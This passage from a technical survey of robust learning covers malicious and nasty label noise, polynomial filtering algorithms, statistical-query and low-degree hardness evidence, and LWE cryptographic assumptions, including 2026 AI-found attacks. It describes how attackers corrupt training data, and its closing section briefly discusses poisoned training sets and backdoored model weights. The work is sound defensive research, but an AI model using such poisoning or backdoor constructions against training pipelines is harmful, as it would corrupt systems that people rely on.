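This lets the two general methods mentioned earlier work under nasty noise too. One is a form of boosting, which turns learners that barely beat guessing into accurate ones. The other, from Kearns and Li, makes any efficient learner for clean data more tolerant of noise. If the learner needs 1,000 clean examples, the method raises the noise rate it can tolerate from about 0.1% to about 0.7%, up to constants.

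### A key hidden in the labels

When the learner only has to handle one known input distribution, the argument about invoices fails, because deleting the invoices produces a distribution that the learner's guarantee doesn't cover. Blanc and colleagues prove that the gap between the two kinds of noise can then be arbitrarily large. For any ratio r, there are a class of functions and a noise rate η such that, on uniformly random inputs, an efficient algorithm learns the class under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is arguably the weakest assumption in cryptography, and it implies that pseudorandom functions exist. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with its secret key, but its outputs look random to any efficient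 algorithm without the key.

The inputs fall into two parts. On the "value side", say 99% of the inputs, a pseudorandom function determines the labels. The other 1%, the "key side", is divided into many blocks. All inputs in a block have the same label, which is one bit of a codeword from which the function's key can be computed. With clean data, the learner can read the codeword off the blocks, compute the key and predict every label.

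The codewords have at most one −1 in every 256 bits, and the rest are +1. A nasty attacker finds the blocks labelled −1 and flips all their labels to +1. The key side then looks the same whatever the codeword was, so the learner can get no information about the key from it. The attacker corrupts at most 0.39% of the key side, or 0.0039% of all the data.

A malicious attacker can't flip a bit undetected, because nearly all the honest examples in a block remain. If a block has 100 honest examples labelled −1, the attacker can only add about 100 false ones labelled +1. The learner sees both labels in a block that should have only one. It can't tell which is right, but it knows the block is corrupted, so it marks the bit as erased. Erasures do much less damage than undetected flips. Blanc and colleagues choose the code so that, even with almost 3.7% of the bits erased, an efficient algorithm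 can produce a short list of codewords that includes the right one. The learner tests each candidate on the labelled data and keeps the one that fits best.

Suppose there are 10 million training examples, with 1,000 blocks of about 100 on the key side. At most three blocks are labelled −1, so a nasty attacker needs to change only about 300 examples. A malicious attacker with 3,600 can erase 36 blocks, and the learner still recovers the codeword. (A real instance would need far more blocks, since so few would allow too few possible keys.)

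The proof also needs an extractor, because a pseudorandom function is secure only if its key is close to uniformly random, and a string of nearly all +1s isn't. The extractor uses a few additional random bits, which are also part of the target function, to condense the codeword into a shorter, nearly random key. These bits are few enough that the learner can try every combination.

In this construction, the ratio between the two noise rates grows only logarithmically as the −1s become rarer. One −1 in 256 bits gives a ratio of about 9. A ratio of 20 requires one in about 390,000, and a ratio of 100 requires fewer than one in 10²⁹, so the codeword would have to be longer than any data set. Blanc and colleagues describe the class as artificial and leave open which natural conditions would keep the gap small.

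The gap is purely computational, since a learner with unlimited time could find the key from the value side alone. It is consistent with the equivalence for learners that must handle every distribution, because some distributions leave out the key side, and no efficient algorithm can learn this class on those distributions even from clean data.

### Discarding contradictions

The learner in that construction uses contradictory labels as evidence of tampering. When the same input appears once with +1 and once with −1, a more obvious response is to discard both examples. Blanc and colleagues call algorithms that do this ICE algorithms, for "ignore contradictory examples". Correlational SQ algorithms are a natural example, because a contradictory pair adds zero to every average they can query.

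For ICE algorithms, an attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt gains at most a factor of two in the noise rate, even when the input distribution is fixed. Suppose a nasty attacker replaces 50 examples. A malicious attacker can produce the same result with 100 replacements. It uses 50 to contradict the examples that the nasty attacker would have removed, which makes the algorithm discard them, and 50 to add the same false examples. An efficient ICE algorithm that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can therefore be converted into an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2, with almost the same error.

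The factor of two is the best possible, again assuming one-way functions. Suppose η is 1% and the key side holds 1.1% of the inputs. A nasty attacker with a rate of 0.55% can replace half of the key side with contradictions of the other half, which leaves no information about the key. A malicious attacker with the full 1% can neutralise only about 92% of the blocks. The learner guesses those bits at random and gets about 46% of all the bits wrong. Because this error is below 50%, the learner can use a suitable code to recover a short list of possible keys.

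The guesses must be random, with probabilities that depend on how many examples of each label remain. If the learner used a majority vote, the attacker could flip a bit for certain with one more false example than it takes to cancel the honest ones. With random guesses, the attacker needs about twice as many examples to do this.

### What a defender can control

A defender who designs the collection process can sometimes choose which kind of noise to face. Suppose emails reach the training set through 100 servers and an attacker controls five of them. If the defender routes each email through a random server, the attacker can tamper only with the 5% that happen to reach its servers, and the noise is malicious. The noise is still malicious, up to polynomial factors, even if the attacker sees the entire sample before tampering. If the attacker can choose which emails pass through its servers,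 or can edit the finished database, the noise is nasty. For a learner that must handle any distribution and gives fixed labels, random routing roughly halves the best guaranteed error. When the distribution is fixed, random routing may also determine whether efficient learning is possible.

In theory, keeping the data secret is less valuable because a defender with enough data can subsample instead. The subsample must be random and unpredictable to the attacker.

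A small amount of data that the attacker can't corrupt can help more. If the defender collects a holdout set separately, after training, the attacker can't tailor the models to it, and ordinary testing works again. Trustworthy unlabelled inputs also help, since they can stand in for knowing the input distribution. For a class of VC dimension v and an excess error of ε, Blanc's method needs on the order of v/ε⁴ unlabelled inputs, compared with v/ε² labelled examples. With v = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is about 1.6 million unlabelled inputs and 4,000 labelled examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

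## What can efficient learners still guarantee?

When the clean inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian, an attacker who corrupts both inputs and labels does little more harm to an efficient learner than one who corrupts only labels. This holds for halfspaces and many other natural classes. Until 2025, researchers widely believed otherwise. Polynomial regression, the standard method for handling wrong labels, fails when inputs can be wrong too, and the fixes known at the time covered fewer classes or gave larger errors.

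### Filtering with polynomials

Polynomial regression relies on some polynomial being close to the target on typical inputs, but that polynomial can take enormous values on other inputs. For a halfspace through the origin, the degree-3 polynomial with the least squared error is about 1.2z − 0.133z³, where z = w·x. Its value at z = 100 is about −133,000, so one such input among 1,000 examples adds about 133 to its average distance from the labels. The regression then picks a different polynomial, which may be useless on ordinary inputs. Discarding inputs far from the origin doesn't help, because clean inputs in high dimensions are just as far away, and the defender can't compute z without knowing w.

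Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, solve this with a filter like the one for means, but with polynomials in place of directions:

1. Use a reference sample of clean, unlabelled inputs to determine which polynomials are close to 0, on average, on clean data.
2. Among these, find the polynomial p with the largest average over the training inputs. If this average is small, stop.
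3. Otherwise, find a cutoff that |p| exceeds more than twice as often on the training inputs as on the reference inputs. Delete the training inputs above it and return to step 2.

Apart from a small initial loss, the filter deletes at least as many planted inputs as clean ones.

The learner doesn't know q, the polynomial close to the target, so it can't check q directly. But the filter checks every low-degree polynomial that is close to 0 on average on clean data, and q² − 1 is one of them because the target is always +1 or −1. The planted inputs that remain after filtering therefore add hardly more to q's average distance from the target than the same number of wrong labels would, so polynomial regression works again.

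The resulting error is at most 2η + ε. Suppose the attacker replaces 100 of 1,000 examples, and the filter deletes 60 of the planted examples and 60 clean ones. The classifier may then be wrong on about 40 of the remaining examples, the 60 clean examples the filter deleted, and the 100 original examples the attacker replaced, or about 200 in all.

This works for any class that low-degree polynomials approximate in squared distance, on Gaussian inputs, log-concave inputs or uniformly random strings of ±1. For intersections of k halfspaces, it reduced the exponent of d from about k⁶ to about log k (for a fixed ε). It also gave the first non-trivial algorithms for convex sets and monotone functions.

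With a stricter setting, the filter can also handle an attacker who adds more examples than there are clean ones. If the best function in the class makes 50 mistakes on the whole data set, and 1,000 of the examples are clean, the learner's error is at most about 5%, however many examples the attacker added. This guarantee requires "sandwiching" polynomials, one always above the target and one always below it, that are close to each other on average.

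Monotone functions show why ordinary approximation is not enough here. A function of ±1 coordinates is monotone if raising a coordinate never lowers its value. Suppose the target is constant, and the attacker doubles the data by adding random inputs with the opposite label. The labels then look like coin tosses, so no learner can tell which constant is the target. Yet some monotone function almost certainly fits all the data, because monotonicity restricts the labels of two inputs only if one is at least as high as the other in every coordinate. For two random inputs with d = 100 coordinates, the chance of this is less than one in a trillion. A learner with the guarantee just described therefore needs exponentially many examples.

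### From 2η to η

No learner with fixed labels can achieve an error below 2η. Blanc proved that a learner with randomised labels can reach η if it knows the input distribution, but his learner relied on exhaustive search. In September 2026 Klivans and colleagues reached η + ε efficiently, using the same measure of how much corruption each candidate target would require.

To compute this measure, called a corruption certificate, the learner chooses a rule that flags some of the inputs. The certificate for a candidate c is

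Pr[c(x) ≠ y or x is flagged] − Pr[x is flagged],

where the first probability is over the training sample and the second over clean inputs. In the earlier example, a region that should hold 20% of the inputs holds 24%, and c disagrees with another 6% of the labels. Flagging the region gives 30% − 20% = 10%. If c is the true target, the two probabilities are nearly equal on clean data, and an attacker who replaces a fraction η of the examples can raise the difference by at most η. The true target's certificate is therefore at most about η, as long as the flagging rule is simple enough to avoid overfitting.

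The algorithm keeps a weighted collection of candidates and repeats four steps:

1. Label every input by a majority vote of the collection.
2. For each candidate c, flag inputs at random. Where c is in the minority, never flag. Where c is in the majority, flag with probability m/(1 + m), where m is the majority's share of the vote minus the minority's.
3. Score each candidate. The score is the error that the vote would have if c were the target, minus c's certificate.
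4. Use ERM to find a candidate that has scored well so far, and shift some weight to it.

A high score means the vote does badly against a candidate that would require little corruption. The flagging rule keeps the collection's average score from rising above 0. Suppose 80% of the weight votes +1 at some input, so that m is 0.6 and the majority's flagging probability is 0.375. The vote is wrong for 20% of the collection, and the average chance of a flag is 0.8 × 0.375 = 30%, so clean inputs like this one add 50% to the average score. A training example with this input subtracts the share of candidates that either disagree with its label or flag it. That share is 20% + 30% = 50% if the label is +1, and 80% if it is −1. The total therefore can't be positive, and the same holds for any other split.

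Klivans and colleagues combine this with an online optimiser, a method for making a series of choices that together score nearly as much as the best single choice would have. The collection never scores more than 0 in a round, so no single candidate can average much more than 0 over all the rounds. This holds for the true target even though the learner never identifies it. The vote's average error against the target over the rounds is therefore at most slightly more than the target's certificate, or about η. To classify a new input, the learner picks a round at random and uses that round's vote.

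Each round needs one call to ERM, because a candidate's score is a weighted sum of its labels plus a constant, and maximising such a sum is the same as fitting weighted examples. The paper sets the number of rounds to (300/ε)⁴, which is polynomial in 1/ε but too large to be practical. For ε = 0.1, it is about 8 × 10¹³.

### Running times without an ERM solver

ERM is NP-hard for halfspaces in the worst case, so Klivans and colleagues give a second version that doesn't need an ERM solver. It replaces the collection with a single low-degree polynomial, the majority vote with the polynomial's sign, and the calls to ERM with gradient steps on the polynomial's coefficients. Planted inputs can again give the polynomials enormous values. Running the 2025 filter once at the start would be enough for classes with sandwiching polynomials, but apparently not for others, so the new algorithm filters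 in every round, with weights that depend on the current polynomial. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra completed the proof that this works for every class with ordinary low-degree approximations in squared distance.

The table gives the running time for error η + ε and the resulting exponent of d for two values of ε, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Inputs | Running time | Exponent at ε = 0.25 | Exponent at ε = 0.1 |
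|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with s = 100 leaves | Uniform ±1 | d^(log(s/ε)) | 6 | 7 |
| One halfspace | Gaussian or uniform ±1 | d^(1/ε²) | 16 | 100 |
| Intersection of k = 10 halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform ±1 | d^(log(k)/ε²) | 37 | 230 |
| Any function of k = 10 halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform ±1 | d^(k²/ε²) | 1,600 | 10,000 |

All of these are polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but most are impractical. With d = 100, an exponent of 7 means 10¹⁴ steps, which is slow but possible. An exponent of 16 means 10³² steps, which is infeasible. Polynomial regression has similar exponents when only the labels are wrong, so contamination does not cause the long running times.

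It isn't clear that these exponents are necessary. The lower bounds for agnostic learning rule out fast algorithms with error OPT + ε against the corrupted labels. A learner with error η + ε against the clean target guarantees only about 2·OPT + ε against the corrupted labels, so a fast one wouldn't contradict the lower bounds. In their 2025 paper, Klivans and colleagues make the same point about learners with error 2η + ε, which guarantee about 3·OPT + ε. The lower bounds do apply to a harder version of the problem, in which no function in the class fits even the clean labels perfectly, and the learner's error may exceed that of the best function on clean data by at most 2η + ε. They apply because this version is agnostic learning when there is no attacker. The 2025 algorithm solves this version too.

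### If wrong labels are manageable, so are wrong inputs

For Gaussian or uniform ±1 inputs, Klivans and colleagues prove that if an efficient SQ algorithm can learn a natural class agnostically, some efficient algorithm can also learn it under nasty noise. The known SQ lower bounds imply that efficient agnostic learning is possible only if low-degree polynomials approximate the functions in the class with small average absolute error. The algorithm for nasty noise requires small average squared error, which is a stronger condition because squaring magnifies rare large errors.

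To bridge the gap, we start with a polynomial q of degree ℓ whose average distance from the target is at most ε. Wherever the sign of q is wrong, q is off by at least 1, so the sign is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. We can therefore treat the sign of q as the target and count its disagreements with the real target as a little extra contamination. The sign of any degree-ℓ polynomial can be approximated well in squared distance by a polynomial of degree about ℓ²/ε⁴. This follows from a 2011 result for Gaussian inputs, but for ±1 inputs the theorem depends on a result that OpenAI released in 2026 as part of its work on the Gotsman–Linial conjecture, which concerns how easily such functions change when one coordinate flips.

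As a result, the exponent of d rises from ℓ to ℓ²/ε⁴. For ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.1, it rises from 10 to 1,000,000, up to constants. Halfspaces avoid this increase because they rarely change value when the input moves slightly. For such functions, the blurring argument for polynomial regression also gives a polynomial of much lower degree that is close enough for the contamination algorithm.

The class that Blanc and colleagues built around a hidden key is consistent with this theorem. The nasty attack on it changes only labels, so no efficient algorithm can learn that class even in the agnostic model.

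### Halfspaces on yes/no features

A defender who accepts a larger error can avoid exponents that grow with 1/ε. Algorithms that do this for halfspaces on Gaussian inputs have existed for years, even for nasty noise. They rely on few inputs lying near the boundary, which may not hold for yes/no features. For example, if a halfspace compares x₁ + x₂ with 0, half of all ±1 inputs lie exactly on its boundary.

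*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithm for robustly learning halfspaces on uniform ±1 inputs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Its error is O(OPT^(1/25)) + ε when only labels are wrong, and a constant power of η, plus ε, under nasty noise.

The algorithm starts by averaging y·xᵢ for each coordinate i, since the coordinates with the largest weights have the largest averages. Each term is 1 or −1, so an attacker can't move an average by more than 2η. The next step uses a theorem that every halfspace on these inputs is close to one of two types:

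- Only a few coordinates matter. Linear programming on those coordinates then finds the halfspace.
- A few weights are large and the many others are small and of similar size. The small ones together act like Gaussian noise, so the probability of the label +1 rises smoothly with the weighted sum of the large coordinates. The algorithm fits this curve much as in logistic regression. It then removes outliers and finds the small weights by minimising a convex penalty.

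The algorithm tries both and keeps the classifier that does best on fresh examples. (To make this safe under nasty noise, it relies on the equivalence between attackers who see the sample and attackers who don't.)

The steps that involve only a few coordinates (about 1/ε⁸) have no protection against corruption. They work because they need so few examples that all of them are probably clean. However, the analysis requires corruption to be as rare as ε²⁵, so the guarantee is weak. If the hidden constant is one, OPT^(1/25) is below one half only if fewer than one label in 33 million is wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think the exponent might be improved.

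### Outliers that low moments can't reveal

A simpler method works for halfspaces with a margin, meaning that no clean input lies within some distance of the boundary. It gives less weight to suspected outliers, then minimises the hinge loss, the penalty used by support vector machines. Shen proved in 2025 that this method tolerates a constant rate of malicious noise, but the constant is 2⁻³², or about one example in four billion. The method also needs a wider margin to reach a smaller error.

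Xiaoyu Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, traces both limitations to the method's use of variance checks to find outliers. Suppose 2% of the data are genuine points at distance 10 from the centre along some direction, and the attacker adds another 1% in the same places. The planted points add only 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance, which may be within the normal range. But their pull on the hinge loss is proportional to distance, so it totals 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. In general, a fraction η of planted points can keep a pull of order √η, because a variance check cannot separate them from the genuine points around them.

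Checking moments up to degree 2t reduces the pull to order η^(1−1/(2t)), in time n^O(t). For η = 1%, this bound without its leading factor is 0.1 for t = 1, 0.03 for t = 2 and 0.016 for t = 5. The leading factor grows in proportion to t, so raising the degree eventually stops helping. Li also shows that with a margin of order 1/√d, the degree has to grow like log(1/ε) to reach error ε.

Li shows that the largest fraction of the data an attacker can hide at a given point from this kind of check is exactly the value of the Christoffel function, which data analysts use to detect outliers. For Gaussian data, an attacker can hide about 1% of the data ten standard deviations from the mean if the defender checks the first two moments, and about 0.02% if the defender checks the first four. These barriers apply only to methods that learn about the clean distribution through its low moments, so other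 efficient algorithms may do better.

### A trusted sample of inputs

Both algorithms by Klivans and colleagues need a reference sample of inputs that the attacker has not touched. The inputs don't need labels. Blanc points out that people normally use unlabelled data because it is cheaper, but here it also lowers the best achievable error from 3η/2 to η.

The learner uses the reference sample to tell what clean data look like, so the sample is worth protecting. An attacker who could plant the same inputs in both the sample and the training data, at the same rate, would make them look normal. The sample also has to be up to date. If a defender uses last year's email as the reference and 3% of email has changed since then, the algorithm with an ERM solver in effect treats the change as extra corruption. Its error guarantee becomes three percentage points worse for last year's email and up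 to six points worse for this year's.

A defender can sometimes use the filter to detect that the assumed input distribution is wrong. Klivans and colleagues (2025) describe a learner that rejects the data if the filter deletes more than a fraction τ + ε/2 of the examples. Otherwise, it outputs a classifier with error at most OPT + τ + ε on the distribution that produced the data. With high probability, it accepts any data whose inputs come from a distribution within total variation distance τ of the assumed one. The method again requires sandwiching polynomials, which halfspaces have for any log-concave distribution.

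Some algorithms for label noise already work across broad families of input distributions without a reference sample. Klivans and colleagues left open whether the same is possible under nasty noise.

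## How strong is the evidence for hardness?

SQ lower bounds and reductions both have weaknesses as evidence for hardness. Some efficient algorithms beat SQ bounds, and in 2026 AI systems overturned beliefs close to those the reductions depend on.

### Algorithms that beat SQ bounds

Gaussian elimination learns a parity from clean labels by adding individual examples together modulo 2 until all but one coordinate cancels. Averages over the distribution can't replicate these exact combinations. With 100 coordinates, each sum contains about 50 examples. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sum has the right label only when an even number of its 50 labels are wrong, which happens 50.3% of the time, barely more often than chance.

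Noise makes this approach much slower, but it still outperforms SQ algorithms. The algorithm in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000) adds far fewer examples at a time. Given five million examples with 100 coordinates each, it can easily find pairs that agree on the first 20, and adding such a pair cancels those 20. Four rounds cancel 80 coordinates with only 16 original examples in each sum, so 59% of the sums have the right label. The learner can then test all of the million or so parities on the remaining 20 coordinates. With the same number of examples, an SQ algorithm would need more than 10²³ queries. The running time still grows almost exponentially, like 2^O(d/log d), so the result is consistent with the belief that noisy parities are hard.

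Lattice basis reduction is the other known escape. Suppose the data are Gaussian except along a secret direction v, where every point lies at exactly +1 or −1. This distribution matches three moments of a Gaussian, so an SQ algorithm that runs in polynomial time needs about d² examples. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* shows that d + 1 examples are enough:

1. Any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy some equation c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0, and ordinary linear algebra finds the numbers cᵢ.
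2. Along v, this equation becomes c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … = 0, where each sᵢ is the unknown +1 or −1.
3. The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, looks for small whole numbers that combine the cᵢ to give zero. If the cᵢ are precise enough, the only such numbers in the range it searches are the signs sᵢ and their multiples.
4. Once the signs are known, v·xᵢ = sᵢ is a system of linear equations for v.

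Noise destroys the precision that LLL's guarantee requires. LLL guarantees only that the whole numbers it finds are at most exponentially larger than the smallest possible ones. For d = 100, this leaves more than 10^1,500 combinations, and some of them come extremely close to zero by chance. The guarantee rules these out only if the points lie at +1 or −1 to more than 1,000 decimal places. Measurements and ordinary 16-digit computer arithmetic are far less exact.

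LLL undermines one construction described earlier. For linear regression with exact clean responses, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues proved their SQ bound using errors that are all multiples of a fixed spacing, such as 0.025. Dividing by the spacing turns the errors into whole numbers, which the steps above recover from about d examples. Their conjecture that the problem is hard may still be true, because an attacker can choose errors that aren't multiples of a fixed spacing. But the SQ bound is weak evidence for it, since the proof uses data that an efficient algorithm can handle.

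The attacks on the mean and covariance of a Gaussian spread the data smoothly along the secret direction, so there is no exact relation for LLL to find.

### Low-degree tests

A low-degree test computes a polynomial of the numbers in a data set and uses its value to decide whether the data contain hidden structure. Its score is how much the hidden structure changes the polynomial's average, divided by the polynomial's standard deviation when nothing is hidden. The test works if the score is large.

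For example, take a million people and a planted clique of 200. The simplest test uses the number of pairs who know each other, which is a polynomial of degree 1. The clique adds about 10,000 pairs, but the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of 354,000, so the score is 0.03. A corrected count of trios who all know one another has degree 3 and scores only 0.003. Counting pairs would score 2.8 if the clique had 2,000 people.

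Researchers can often calculate the best score that any polynomial of a given degree can achieve. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, Samuel Hopkins conjectured that for a broad class of noisy, symmetric problems, these scores predict the running time of every algorithm. Roughly, if all polynomials of degree D fail, every algorithm needs time exponential in D, up to logarithmic factors. Under this conjecture, the failure of all polynomials of degree slightly above log n would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

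Low-degree bounds and SQ bounds often agree, but their agreement adds little evidence of hardness. In *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (2020), Brennan, Bresler and three colleagues showed that when the data consist of independent examples, a bound of one kind implies a bound of the other under mild conditions. Both methods depend on how strongly two randomly chosen candidates are correlated. Both also fail to account for the same algorithms. In *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), Zadik, Song and colleagues found that LLL outperforms low-degree tests and sum-of-squares programs on noiseless problems like the one above.

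*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the usual defence, which is that such algorithms stop working when the data are noisy. It constructs a noisy, symmetric problem on graphs with N vertices. Low-degree tests fail on this problem up to a degree of nearly N, so the conjecture predicts that solving it takes almost exponential time, but an algorithm solves it in time N^O(log N).

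The construction is based on recovering a secret polynomial over a finite field from noisy values. If the polynomial's coefficients are random, any small set of its values looks completely random, so a test that combines only a few values at a time reveals nothing about it. The noise also stops Gaussian elimination, but error-correcting codes use the same kind of polynomial, and their decoding algorithms can recover it even when many values are wrong.

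The counterexample refutes the conjecture for running times slightly above polynomial but leaves open the version that rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. It is artificial, and nobody has found similar algebraic structure in contaminated Gaussian data. Still, adding noise to a problem is not enough to make a low-degree bound trustworthy, because it also matters whether the hidden structure resembles a code.

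### What the reductions assume

The table sorts the main reductions from earlier sections by their assumptions.

| Assumption | What it implies is hard | Hard instances |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Fitting noisy data with a halfspace or a ReLU, if the output must be one | Worst case |
| One-way functions exist | Learning some artificial classes under nasty noise, though malicious noise is manageable | Typical |
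| LWE takes more than polynomial time | Estimating mixtures of very many Gaussians | Typical |
| LWE takes nearly exponential time | Learning halfspaces with Massart noise, and coming close to OPT with Gaussian inputs | Typical |
| Random XOR formulas with errors are hard | Beating guessing with noisy halfspaces and arbitrary inputs | Typical |
| Planted clique is hard, even with a hint | Estimating a contaminated sparse mean from fewer than about k² examples | Typical |
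| Small-set expansion is hard | Certifying that fourth moments are small in every direction | Worst case |

The first four assumptions form a chain of implications. If solving LWE takes nearly exponential time, then it takes more than polynomial time, which implies that one-way functions exist, which in turn implies P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is therefore the safest assumption, but it supports the narrowest conclusion, since a defender can avoid that result by using another kind of classifier. The theorems about Gaussian inputs hold whichever classifier the defender uses, but they need the strongest assumption, that LWE takes nearly exponential time.

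Nobody has derived the remaining three assumptions from LWE, so they need their own evidence. Nobody has broken the planted clique assumption in decades of trying, but the version with a hint is newer. Assumptions about random formulas have a worse record. In 2014 Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz based several hardness results for learning on a broad assumption about random constraint problems, and Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted it a year later. Daniely's theorem about halfspaces uses a narrower assumption about XOR formulas, which their result does not refute.

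### Worst cases and typical cases

If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances. NP-hardness alone doesn't determine how common those instances are or provide a way to find them. An attacker therefore can't use it to construct an intractable training set, and the training set the attacker produces may be an easy instance.

An assumption that typical instances are hard is more useful to an attacker than one about worst-case instances. An attacker can create a learning with errors (LWE) instance in a fraction of a second by picking a random secret and random coefficients, then computing the right-hand sides with small errors added. If the assumption is true, almost every instance made this way is hard.

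LWE also has no easy secrets. Take the equation 14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8, modulo 17. Adding 14 to the right-hand side gives 5, and the equation now holds for a secret whose first number is larger by 1. Anyone can turn an unknown secret into a uniformly random one by choosing a random shift for each of its four numbers and adjusting every equation to match. An algorithm that succeeded for only 1% of secrets could therefore find any secret after a few hundred random shifts.

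Regev's theorem connects the hardness of random LWE instances to that of lattice problems on the hardest lattices. This is unusual, since nobody knows how to derive the typical hardness of any problem from P ≠ NP. But these lattice problems require only approximate answers, and they are not believed to be NP-hard at the required accuracy. LWE could therefore be easy even if P ≠ NP.

The size of the errors matters too. If every error is −1, 0 or 1, as in the small example above, then the difference e between the two sides of an equation satisfies e(e − 1)(e + 1) = 0. This is an exact equation of degree 3 in the secret numbers. Treating every product of up to three of them as a new unknown makes it linear. With 500 secret numbers there are about 21 million such products, and Gaussian elimination works again if there are at least that many equations. Arora and Ge published this attack in 2011.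 It becomes slow when the errors grow with the number of secret numbers ℓ, and Regev's theorem requires errors of at least about √ℓ.

### The lattice results of November 2026

The attack that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 applies to versions of LWE whose coefficients are not independent. In these versions, one row of n random numbers generates a block of n equations, for instance by shifting the row one place at a time and changing some signs. This makes keys much smaller, because only that row has to be stored. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored this structure, and cryptographers treated such problems as being as hard as unstructured ones of the same size.

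The new quantum algorithm exploits the structure. If an instance has k components of size n, its running time is

n^(poly(k) · log n),

according to CIRG, the panel of cryptographers that assessed the results. For a fixed k, this is only slightly more than polynomial in n. But as Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, pointed out in an update that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, the time is also exponential in a polynomial of k. The US standards based on these problems keep n at 256 and raise k for more security. Even for the smallest versions, CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations.

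The attack scales badly in k, which also suggests why it doesn't carry over to the learning theorems. Those theorems use plain LWE, which has no repeating blocks, so an instance with ℓ unknowns corresponds to n = 1 and k = ℓ. Adding unknowns therefore increases only k.

Anthropic published three other papers with the attack. CIRG considers the findings that support unstructured lattices, together with Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on them, meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers. CIRG has also asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. A failed search is weak evidence of hardness unless outsiders know how thorough it was. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) described generic LWE as apparently unbroken and expected cryptographers to fall back on it.

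Structured LWE had a worst-case guarantee too, so such guarantees should be treated with caution. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had argued in June that the guarantee for one version, ring-LWE, gave little assurance because it assumes that problems on "ideal" lattices are hard, and earlier attacks had weakened confidence in that assumption. A worst-case guarantee is reassuring only if there is good reason to think the problem it starts from is hard. The guarantee for plain LWE starts from arbitrary lattices, which don't have the structure that these attacks exploit.

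OpenAI and Anthropic have also found weaknesses in other cryptography now used on the internet and are withholding the methods. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports that, according to the companies, these discoveries are separate from the lattice papers and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. That makes an undisclosed attack on lattices in general unlikely, although the companies don't name the affected algorithms in their statement.

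### How safe is "nearly exponential"?

An assumption about the exact speed of the best algorithm can fail even if the problem remains hard. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) failed in this way in October 2026. ETH concerns formulas with N true-or-false unknowns and clauses that each involve at most three of them. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause is NP-complete, and under ETH, this takes at least c^N steps for some constant c above 1. Many lower bounds in computer science assume ETH.

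An OpenAI model refuted ETH with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than c^N for every c above 1. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search until a formula has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store. This practical limit doesn't affect the theoretical result, so every lower bound that assumes ETH is now unsupported.

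None of the reductions in the table assumes ETH, but the nearly exponential hardness of LWE is a similar claim. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, applies a theorem from the ETH work to structured LWE. If that theorem holds, some versions of structured LWE can be solved in time 2^O(N/√log N), where N is the number of bits in the encoding. Like the SAT algorithm, this attack offers no advantage at any practical size.

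The case for the hardness of plain LWE has also weakened slightly. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves it in time 2^Θ(ℓ/ln ln ℓ) for ℓ unknowns, using only slightly more than ℓ equations. The result covers cases where the modulus is a power of ℓ and the errors are smaller than any power of ℓ, and cases where the errors are a power of ℓ and the modulus is much larger. It doesn't cover the common case in which both are powers of ℓ.

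In the cases they cover, these algorithms would contradict an assumption that LWE takes time 2^(cℓ) for some constant c. The learning theorems make a weaker assumption, that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(ℓ^δ) for any δ below 1. Dividing the exponent ℓ by ln ln ℓ or √log ℓ doesn't contradict this weaker assumption, because the result still exceeds ℓ^δ when ℓ is large enough.

A larger improvement in LWE algorithms would weaken the hardness theorems for learning without necessarily making the learning problems easy. For halfspaces on Gaussian inputs with d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, the secret in the reduction by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren has about 10,000 bits, up to constants. If LWE takes nearly exponential time, a learner therefore needs close to 2^10,000 steps. An LWE algorithm that took 2^√ℓ steps for a secret of ℓ bits would lower this bound to about 2^100, or d⁵. If LWE had a polynomial-time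 algorithm, the reduction would give no bound, and the main remaining evidence would be the SQ bound of d^Ω(1/ε²).

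## Is a poisoned training set easier to check than finished weights?

A poisoned training set is often easier to check than finished weights. An attacker who can only mislabel training examples has to teach the model a secret rule, and a defender can learn any rule that a model can learn from examples. An attacker who builds the model can also insert rules that can't be learned from examples. However, a defender checking a training set has to know which examples to learn the rule from, and for some poisoned data sets, no known efficient algorithm can identify them.

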